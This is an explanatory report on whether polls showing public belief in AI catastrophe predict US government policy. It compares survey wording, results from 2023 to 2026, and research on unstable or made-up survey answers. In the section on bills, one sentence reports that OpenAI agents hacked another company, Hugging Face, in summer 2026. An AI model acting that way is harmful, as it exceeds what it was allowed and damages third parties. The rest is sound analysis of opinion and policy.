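# Does public belief in near-term AI catastrophe predict changes in government policy?

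## The question and the rival answers

Polls in several countries have found that large shares of the public think artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Journalists and campaigners often take these results as a sign that governments will soon act. In mid-September 2026 the London firm Public First polled American adults for Politico, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). No federal law on that risk had followed by early December. Members of Congress were circulating bills and discussion drafts but had no clear consensus on what a final law might contain, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

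Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature, so the gap alone shows little. The question for readers of such polls is whether knowing the 63% figure would have improved a forecast of government policy.

Catastrophe belief, which these polls try to measure, is a survey respondent's stated view that AI may well cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. Near-term means within about ten years, but most surveys' questions give no date, so a respondent who expects catastrophe in 2090 counts the same as one who expects it in 2030. The insiders whose warnings were widely reported that September were more specific. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems under control, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

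### Three answers

The leading-indicator answer is that belief predicts policy. Politicians want to keep their seats, so they will eventually legislate against a disaster that most of their voters fear, and polls can detect that fear before a law passes. Politico read its own September findings this way, writing that they "signal an emerging tech-skeptical realignment of American politics", aGpassage quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of a Politico poll in six Western countries, presents the results as a warning to governments that they could face a backlash if they do nothing. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that favours compulsory audits of AI developers, told AP that she had grown more optimistic about federal rules, partly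 because the public had become more engaged. She also mentioned the laws that several states had begun to pass, which a forecaster could have counted without a poll.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) make a milder version of this claim in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a long review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They open by saying that public views will shape where AI policy goes, and they offer this as a reason for studying attitudes. Like Politico's and Purser's claims, theirs is an expectation, and it still needs to be tested.

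The media answer is that belief only reflects media attention, the volume of news coverage of a subject in a given period. Few people have any first-hand way to judge whether a machine could end the human race, so they take their estimate from the news and drop it when the news moves on. A poll would then measure coverage, but more slowly and at greater cost than counting headlines. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on September 20, 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that large AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That shows the coverage reached people, but not that it changed their beliefs. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the effect of news coverage on which issues people consider important, and coverage could have that effect without changing belief.

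One series of polls fits the media answer poorly. In early October, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. If belief only followed the news, the September coverage should have raised it, unless earlier coverage had already persuaded everyone open to persuasion.

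The common-cause answer is that events and warnings from prominent insiders change media coverage, public belief and policy together. Belief then correlates with policy but doesn't help predict it once the events and warnings are known. September 2026 looks much like this pattern. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew more than 110 million views on X, and Hubinger publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how the debate then reached lawmakers, investors and ordinary people at the same time.

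Sponsors of bills pointed to events. When Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill on AI agents (software that carries out tasks without human supervision) on 9 September, they cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A sponsor's stated reason is weak evidence, because a politician may cite an incident knowing that it will appeal to frightened voters. The hack also cannot explain all the proposals, since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a 269-page draft with safety rules for the largest AI models on 4 June, some weeks before it (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

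Only an unusual case would clearly distinguish these answers. Suppose belief in catastrophe rose ten points in a year with no incident, resignation or surge of coverage. The leading-indicator answer implies that policy would still follow. The media answer implies that the rise would never happen. On the common-cause answer, belief might rise, perhaps by word of mouth, but this would not change policy in Washington. A mixture is also possible, because the same warning could influence some legislators directly and others through their constituents.

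### What prediction requires

Belief in AI catastrophe can predict policy changes only if that belief varies. American polls show little change. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), and the figure among voters in October 2026 was 62%. The wording and samples differ, so the match may be a coincidence. The comparison between August 2025 and October 2026 is more reliable and also shows little change, although federal activity on AI grew considerably over that period. Dreksler and colleagues list the shortage of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field, so for many questions nobody can say whether belief has changed.

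Belief also has to change before policy does. But almost any poll will precede almost any law, because a firm can field a poll in three days while a statute takes months or years. It is fairer to compare the timing of a poll with the start of the policy process. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, on 3 September. Public First began its interviews for Politico ten days later.

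Last, belief has to improve a forecast that already uses news coverage and the identity of the people in office. Written out, with "step" for a given policy change within a given time, the requirement is that

Pr(step | coverage, office, belief) differs from Pr(step | coverage, office),

and that over many cases the forecast on the left is the more accurate. Take an invented example. A forecaster who knows the coverage and the seat counts puts the chance of a federal safety law within two years at 20%. She then learns that catastrophe belief has risen by ten points. If her best estimate is still 20%, belief has told her nothing new, however alarming the number.

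The baseline should include who holds office because that affects policy so much. In September President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. In November the Democrats won both chambers. Anyone would have revised a forecast on that news alone, though it was hard to say by how much. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

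Belief in AI catastrophe may affect policy by changing who holds office, in which case a test that controls for who holds office will miss part of its effect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That answer could reflect concern about electricity bills or noisy data centers as well as extinction, so it cannot show that belief in catastrophe decided anything. It does show why the test should use information from both before and after an election.

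Public belief can predict policy changes without causing them, or help cause them without predicting them. If insiders' warnings frighten the public within a week and move Congress within a year, belief will rise before policy changes. Polls would then be useful to a forecaster who had no record of the warnings, even though belief did not cause the change. Conversely, a steady majority might deter politicians from opposing a safety bill. Belief would then matter a great deal to the bill's success, but a forecaster could not use a figure that stays near 62% every year to predict when the bill would pass.

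Researchers who study opinion and policy also distinguish congruence from responsiveness. Policy is congruent when it matches majority opinion or moves in the same direction, whatever the cause, and responsive when it changes because opinion changed. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report in *Artificial Intelligence* that 82% of Americans in a June 2018 survey agreed that AI or robots should be carefully managed. Any later law that puts safety duties on AI developers is congruent with that majority. Showing responsiveness would require evidence that opinion moved and that legislators acted on the movement, and a majority already at 82% had little room to grow.

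The link between public belief and policy may also be weak because politicians could safely ignore the voters who report the belief. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll in which 27% of registered voters thought that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% of the sample put AI among their top two issues. Either the belief has low salience, meaning that it weighs little with these voters compared with other issues, especially when they vote, or some of their answers are nonattitudes, which people with no prior opinion make up on the spot.

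### The policy ladder

"Policy" can mean anything from a speech at a hearing to a fine, so saying that public belief predicts policy means little without specifying the kind of action. The policy ladder sorts government action into four levels.

Agenda activity consists of hearings and bills, such as the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. The act would require companies that train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. In mid-September it was still waiting for a hearing, and Saxena adds that eleven related bills had cleared a House committee but had not reached the floor.

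Voluntary commitments are promises that a company can break without legal penalty. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asked frontier developers to submit new models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The accord that six technology companies signed with him in September also counts as a voluntary commitment, since it has no stated consequences for a signatory that ignores it.

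Legally binding rules include the laws on frontier model safety in California, New York and Illinois, and the general regulation on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024.

Enforcement means that a government applies a rule to a particular company. Clear examples are scarce. The closest came in June 2026, when the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public access. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls at the end of the month. The government had compelled a particular company to act, but not under an AI safety statute, and members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis.

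The episode also shows that governments don't always move through the levels of action in order. The federal government attempted something close to enforcement before Congress had passed any safety law to enforce. Some levels are also politically riskier than others. A member of the House can quickly introduce a bill and please worried constituents, whereas a binding rule makes enemies of wealthy companies. Public belief could plausibly predict the less risky actions but not the riskier ones.

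### How the question arose

Whether public fear of AI changes government policy is a recent question. GovAI, then a center at the University of Oxford, took it up in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Twelve percent expected an "extremely bad" result, possibly human extinction, from machines able to do almost all economically relevant work better than the median human. In their report on the survey, Zhang and Dafoe wrote that technologists and policymakers had begun to discuss AI more often, but that public opinion "has not shaped much of these conversations". They expected the public to become more influential over time, as it had on immigration, free trade, international conflicts and climate change. They based this forecast on analogy and gave no date, so it is hard to judge.

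OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and Reuters/Ipsos recorded the 61% figure the following May. The 12% in the earlier survey chose the outcome they expected from a technology that did not yet exist, while the 61% agreed that something could happen, so the two figures do not show a fivefold rise.

Growing alarm did not clearly lead to demand for laws. In November 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that high-profile warnings of extinction had increased public interest in regulating AI, and argued that campaigners should perhaps stop leading with extinction. Ten months later, the warnings were front-page news and members of Congress were drafting bills against superintelligence. GovAI's wording had also become more definite. In 2019 it expected the public to gain influence, and in 2025 it stated that the public's views will shape policy.

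### Steps for judging the inference

A reader of the next alarming poll can work through the following steps in order. If an inference from the poll fails at an early step, the reader can usually skip the rest.

1. Read what the pollster asked. "Could", "likely" and "moderate risk" draw different numbers of people, and a question with no date cannot support a claim about the near term.
2. Check whether the respondents hold the belief firmly or made it up when someone asked.
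3. Find out what the believers want governments to do, and whether they would change their vote over it.
4. Set the polls beside the volume of news coverage and see which moves first, if either does.
5. Consult what political scientists have found about opinion and policy on other issues. Their results give a starting estimate that owes nothing to the excitement over AI.
6. Compare AI with earlier fears of catastrophe, where the policy record is already in.
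7. Count what governments did about AI between 2023 and August 2026, level by level on the ladder.
8. Trace how concern reached the people who made the decisions.
9. Write down a forecast without the poll, then with it, and compare both with what happened. The autumn of 2026 offers a case.
10. Decide how much weight the next such poll deserves, and for which level of policy.

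## What surveys of AI catastrophe ask

Polls of Americans in April and May 2023 produced figures for fear of AI catastrophe ranging from 4% to 61%, mainly because the questions differed. In an April poll of 2,444 people by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, 9% thought it at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. The polling firm YouGov set no time limit in its questions that month, and found that 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, 61% agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future.

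Poll figures on AI catastrophe from 2025 and 2026 range from 16% to 73%. Sampling error in these polls is usually two to four points, so it cannot explain gaps of twenty or fifty points. Most of the spread comes from differences in what pollsters asked and which answers the headline figure combines. The questions fall into five types: concern, graded risk, likelihood, numerical probability, and comparison with other dangers.

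### Concern

Questions about concern measure how people feel about a possibility, and they produce the highest percentages. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The 73% in the headline combines these two groups.

Concern depends on both how likely people think an event is and how severe they think it would be. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can sensibly be very concerned. Rethink Priorities made this criticism of YouGov's question in 2023, adding that some respondents may just be reporting how anxious they feel. YouGov asked about both concern and likelihood for nine possible causes of extinction, and the results sometimes differed. For AI, 46% were concerned and 44% thought it likely to cause extinction. For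 an act of God, 42% were concerned but 62% thought it likely to cause extinction.

Small changes of wording matter within this family too. YouGov (2026) asked Americans in the spring how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 45% were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's figure, published six months later, is 28 points higher. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end", since humanity can survive a threat. The answer options also had different effects, with 18% of YouGov's respondents choosing "not sure" and only about 2% of Quinnipiac's giving no opinion. Excluding those people from both polls narrows the gap to about 20 points. The insiders' warnings of September 2026 came between the two polls and may explain some of the remaining gap, but nobody can say how much, because neither pollster asked the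 other's question.

### Graded risk

Some pollsters ask people to rate the size of the risk. The best known of these polls is Politico's from September 2026, and its 63% is the sum of three answers. According to Anadolu Agency, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, according to a Russian report, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. The remaining 15% or so presumably did not know.

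Seventeen percent of Americans think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, 37% see at least a significant risk, 63% see at least a moderate risk, and 78% see some risk. A headline could accurately report any of these figures, so the choice of cut-off can change the result by 61 points using the same answers. The 63% majority is also hard to interpret because "moderate" is vague. One respondent may mean a 5% chance by it and another may mean 40%.

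Counting only people who see a high risk gives a smaller number. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This is close to the 37% in the Politico poll who chose one of the top two answers. If most people take "high" and "significant" to mean roughly the same thing, the two polls agree, even though their headline figures of 33% and 63% seem to conflict.

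Respondents to the ABC poll also rated other dangers. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Extinction drew the fewest "high risk" answers, at 33%, so people were not choosing that answer indiscriminately.

### Likelihood

Other questions are about whether catastrophe will happen, or whether it could. It is easier to agree that it could, since even a respondent who thinks catastrophe is possible but very unlikely should agree. When Reuters/Ipsos asked in May 2023 whether AI could threaten humanity's future, only 22% disagreed, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk*.

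In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of American adults said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. Many people seem to choose "somewhat likely" when they merely don't want to rule something out. In the same poll, 61% said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% said the same of AI becoming so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. If the same people rated both statements, at least 24% called both at least somewhat likely.

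Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, The Argument, an online magazine, ran the poll that Jain described. In it, 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely, about half the share in the poll from seven months earlier. Because the higher figure came first, more news coverage cannot explain the difference. One difference between the polls is their wording, since a war or collapse that left a few million survivors might count as the destruction of humanity but not as extinction. Another is that registered voters are on average older than adults as a whole, and older people tend to be less worried. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

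Headlines often blur these distinctions. The title of Jain's piece refers to voters who think AI "could" end humanity, although the 27% said extinction was likely. Android Central made the opposite change, writing that most Americans think AI "will" destroy humanity one day, when many of the 53% had called it only somewhat likely. These changes matter because "could", "likely" and "will" get different levels of agreement in surveys.

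### Numerical probability

A pollster can avoid vague words by asking for a percentage. On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median was 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said exactly zero.

A small invented example shows how the mean and the median can differ so much. Suppose ten people give these percentages:

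0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 35, 50, 60, 80

The ten answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26%. The median is 15%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 10% and 20%. The most common answer is 1%. These match Rethink's three figures. Six of the ten people gave answers below the mean. The three most worried people account for 190 of the 260 points, and without them the mean drops to 10%. If the last person raised her answer from 80% to 100%, the mean would rise to 28%, but the median would stay at 15%.

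A headline such as "Americans put the risk at 26%" therefore reflects a minority with very high estimates more than the typical American. The median is a better single figure for a typical respondent. Rethink recommended showing the whole distribution, which also matters for politics because ten people who all answer 26% are a different electorate from ten whose answers range from 0 to 80%.

The same ten answers can also produce different figures for the share of people who "believe" in catastrophe. Nine of the ten are above zero, six are at least 10%, and three are at least 50%. Nine of the respondents might therefore say yes if asked whether AI could end humanity, but only three if asked whether it probably will.

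Rethink warned, however, that respondents might not understand what different percentages imply and that their answers could depend heavily on the response options. Its own polls suggest that the options do matter. In April an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely" on a scale of words, but in June only 13% chose zero. The April questions used shorter time limits, which probably explains some of the difference. Even so, many people seem to treat a 1% chance as "not at all likely", and a pollster who offers only words cannot distinguish them from people who think extinction is impossible.

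### Unprompted and comparative questions

Unlike the questions so far, an open question doesn't suggest AI catastrophe to the respondent. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9% named AI. The most common answers were climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%).

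Rethink took the idea from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers and has asked the public a similar open question since December 2022. The group counts respondents as aware of the risk if their three answers include "robots" or "computers", but "technology" alone does not qualify. Rethink reported in 2024 that the group's earlier surveys found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. All these figures predate the warnings of September 2026, so they don't show current levels.

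Roughly twice as many people choose AI when a survey lists it as an option as when they have to name causes themselves. In 2023, YouGov gave the British public a list and allowed up to three choices, and 17% picked AI. Climate change, by contrast, got 38% from the list and 58% from Rethink's open question. Rethink pointed out that its respondents nearly always named three causes, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two. That should have made all the open-question figures higher, but the figure for AI was still lower. Rethink suggested that people either find the risk plausible only once someone mentions it, or think of it unaided but fear looking silly.

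An April 2023 YouGov poll is further evidence that people report more concern when a question names a cause. Before mentioning any danger, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone worried about that is also worried about the human race ending, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. YouGov attributed the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more likely than the broader one that contains it.

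Comparative questions also use a list, but respondents have to choose some items over others. YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16% picked robots or AI while 55% picked nuclear war. Rethink's 2023 American poll allowed only one choice, which makes people even less likely to pick AI, and 4% chose it while 42% chose nuclear war. People who don't pick AI may still fear it a good deal. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 30% and from nuclear war at 40% will pick nuclear war if allowed only one choice, and the results won't show the 30%.

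### The questions side by side

The table lists the main questions, with the oldest first in each family. Quoted words come from the pollster's question or answer options, and the other descriptions paraphrase published summaries.

| Family | Poll and date | Sample | Question | Result | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ..." | 19% very, 27% somewhat | None |
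| Concern | YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | The same, with AI spelled out | 18% very, 27% somewhat | None |
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat | None |
| Graded risk | Politico/Public First, via Anadolu Agency, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate | None |
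| Graded risk | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, via The Pulse of NH, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | Size of the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" | None |
| Likelihood | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | How likely AI is to end humanity | 44% at least somewhat likely | None |
| Likelihood | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | How likely AI is to cause human extinction | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely | 10 and 50 years |
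| Likelihood | Reuters/Ipsos, via i24NEWS, 9–15 May 2023 | Over 4,440 US adults | Whether AI could threaten humanity's future | 61% agree, 22% disagree | None |
| Likelihood | Yahoo/YouGov, via Android Central, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely | None |
| Likelihood | The Argument, via Jain, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | None |
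| Numerical probability | Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | Percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction | Mean 26%, median 15% | 2100 |
| Comparative | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | The single likeliest cause of human extinction, from a list | 4% AI | None |
| Comparative | YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction", from a list | 16% robots or AI | None |
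| Unprompted | Rethink Priorities, 31 July–2 August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | 9% AI | 100 years |

The surveys also differ in how they recruited respondents. Ipsos drew the ABC sample from a probability-based panel, whose members are recruited at random. YouGov and Rethink Priorities used people who had volunteered for online surveys, and adjusted the results to match the population. Volunteers may be keener on technology than other people, and YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. A panel with too many AI users could therefore exaggerate concern. This effect is probably small compared with the effect of wording. When Rethink adjusted its June 2023 results for how often people used the internet,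 its estimates barely changed.

Four different poll findings of 73% appeared in September and October 2026, so readers should check which one a source is citing. Quinnipiac's 73% measures concern about human survival. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 73% thought safe development more important than staying ahead of other countries. Only the Quinnipiac figure comes close to measuring belief in catastrophe, and it measures concern rather than belief.

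### Questions with a time limit

None of the table's questions from 2025 and 2026 has a time limit in its published form. Rethink's April 2023 item is the only one about extinction from AI within the next ten years, and its result, 9%, is among the lowest in the table. When the same respondents were asked the same question about the next 50 years, the share rose to 22%, so more than half of those who took the risk seriously over 50 years did not expect it within ten.

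Some respondents may have hidden their fears, so Rethink Priorities also asked them to guess what percentage of Americans would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The theory is that people are more candid about others than about themselves. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%. Rethink noted that respondents might have overestimated other people's fears. Even 18% is far below the majorities that questions with no time frame produce.

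In April 2023, YouGov asked how likely the human race was to end within ten years and within a thousand years, without specifying a cause. Eighteen percent thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% within a thousand. The first figure includes people who were thinking of nuclear war, disease or divine judgement, so it is a poor measure of belief in AI catastrophe. The gap between the two figures suggests that many people who accept that humanity may end are thinking of a distant future.

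Since then, pollsters have put time limits on other questions about AI. In its 2026 survey, YouGov asked how capable AI would be "a decade from now" at tasks from translation to surgery, but its question about the end of the human race had no time limit. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) covers the next 20 years, but is about AI's effect on society in general.

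The closest recent substitute is a question in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026). In June and July 2026, the center asked 1,320 American adults what impact AI would have on the United States over the next 10 years. Thirty-nine percent expected a negative impact, including 21% who expected a very negative one. Most of these people may have been thinking of jobs or privacy. But anyone who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity by 2036 would surely have answered "very negative", so 21% is a rough upper limit on the share of adults who believed this. The limit does not apply to people who saw a smaller but real chance of extinction, such as one in ten.

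Evan Hubinger, whose warning Axios reported, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2036 at more than 10%. No poll in the table asked respondents for a percentage chance of this, so the polls can't measure how many Americans agree with him.

Belief in near-term AI catastrophe has been measured only once, in 2023, so nobody can yet test whether policy follows that belief. Researchers can test only whether policy follows belief in a catastrophe with no specified date, and that belief may matter less to a politician who faces voters every two or four years.

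### Comparing polls over time

YouGov found 46% of respondents concerned about extinction in April 2023 and 45% when it repeated the question in spring 2026. Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026 came from a different question, so the 27-point gap between it and YouGov's 2023 figure doesn't measure growth in concern. Concern may have jumped after spring 2026, but only another round of the YouGov question, or an earlier round of Quinnipiac's, could show it.

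In 2023, 17% of British respondents picked AI from YouGov's list, and in 2025, 16% of American respondents did. These similar figures aren't evidence that opinion held steady, because they come from different countries.

Comparisons between groups within a poll are a little safer, because both groups answer the same question. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump were worried about the threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's supporters, according to i24NEWS. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's, according to Anadolu Agency. The parties may have switched positions, but the change could also come from the wording, because the first poll asked about a threat to humanity's future and the second about its destruction, and each party's voters may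 respond differently to those phrases.

Comparing survey results over time requires identical question wording at a minimum, and the population and answer options should match too. Question order can also affect answers, though it did not in the one case YouGov checked. In its first poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about a pause in AI development, quoting fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", before asking about extinction. In its second, it moved the pause question to the end and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible. Concern about extinction was 46% in both polls, but this consistency may not hold for other questions.

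## Checking whether the answers reflect firm beliefs

Even a well-worded poll question about AI catastrophe can get answers from people who have never thought about it. They are unlikely to write to a senator about AI, and may give the opposite answer next month. Survey researchers have studied made-up answers since the 1940s, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI. Their work explains how a poll can overstate the number of believers, and what a reader can check.

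### Opinions on a law that did not exist

In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local people about a fictitious Public Affairs Act. A third of the sample took sides on it, according to *Nonattitudes*, Smith's 1981 review of this research. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and 26% to 31% offered an opinion.

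Far fewer people, only about one in ten, gave an opinion on such items when the interviewer first offered a "no opinion" option. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, repeated the experiment with three invented issues and attributed the opinions people gave largely to pressure to answer, which depends on how interviewers ask the question and handle a "don't know". On ordinary subjects, Schuman and Presser found that offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. This may partly explain why so many more people were undecided on YouGov's 2026 question about extinction than on Quinnipiac's.

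People who answer questions about unfamiliar laws sometimes reason from clues instead of guessing at random. Many of Schuman and Presser's respondents supported the Monetary Control Act because they assumed from its name that it would curb inflation, though it dealt with bank regulation. Someone who has never considered extinction from AI could similarly answer "yes" because she generally distrusts technology companies, and her answer would then reflect that distrust rather than a belief about extinction.

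Knowledge questions can help detect such answers, though people don't need many facts to hold a real opinion. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96% had a view on the importance of a balanced federal budget, but only 3% knew that the budget was in deficit and roughly by how much. Dreksler and colleagues note that AI surveys often assume respondents are familiar with AI instead of measuring it.

### Asking the same people again

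People who hold a firm belief should give the same answer when asked again. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had chosen a side by tossing a coin.

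Converse proposed that the public contains a core of people with fixed opinions, while everyone else answers at random. Suppose the core is a share *c* of those who answer. They all repeat their answer, and half of the others do so by luck, so

c + (1 − c)/2 = 13/20,

which gives c = 0.3. On this model, seven in ten of the people who answered had no opinion on the question. The model fitted almost perfectly for one item, on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. It fitted the others less well, so 30% is an illustration and not an estimate for every issue.

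The timing of the changes supported Converse's view. He could predict people's answers in the third interview as well from the first interview as from the second. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second interview should have predicted those answers better.

Converse's critics blamed the survey questions for the inconsistent answers he had found. Achen (1975) estimated how much inconsistency vague wording would produce and concluded that it accounted for nearly all of it. Smith reviewed the dispute and thought that hidden nonattitudes were fairly common, but that no sharp line separated them from loose opinions, or loose opinions from settled ones.

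Who was right makes little difference to someone reading a poll on AI. "Moderate risk" is vague and extinction is an unfamiliar subject, so both explanations predict unstable answers. Pollsters could test this by re-interviewing the same people some months later and publishing how many changed their answers. The national polls described so far report totals from separate samples, and those totals can stay level while individuals change their answers.

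### Answers from the top of the head

A person can also give different answers on different days without guessing. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) offers an explanation that has become standard. It assumes that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ideas come to mind at that moment. According to adambrown.info's summary of the paper, respondents in the model average those ideas.

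A person can sincerely give opposite answers to the same survey question, depending on which thoughts come to mind. Suppose a man has two alarming thoughts about AI (a film he saw and a researcher who resigned in protest) and three calming ones (chatbots make silly mistakes, past scares came to nothing, and someone would surely switch the AI off). If he thinks of all five, he says that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity. If a pollster has just asked him about AI and cyberattacks, he may think of only the two alarming ones and one calming one, and say that it is likely. To interpret either answer, a reader needs to know which questions came before it and what was in the news that week.

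Open questions suggest fewer answers to respondents. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults that spring. When asked how they felt about AI in general, they most often worried about lack of regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. A few said that even the people building AI didn't seem to feel in control of it. Extinction was not among the most common worries, which fits the low figure from Rethink Priorities' open question in Britain.

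In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller later wrote that his 1992 book had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words for a pollster. Unease about AI could be one of these opinions. People who give shaky answers to a question about extinction may still firmly dislike where the technology is heading.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

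*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a small study that measured belief in AI catastrophe twice in the same people, using anonymous polls at the start and end of a public talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

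For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. They chose among seven bands, from under 5% to above 95%. Of the 89 people whose two surveys the researchers could match, 29 moved to a higher band, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 chose the same band. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved up a whole band, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

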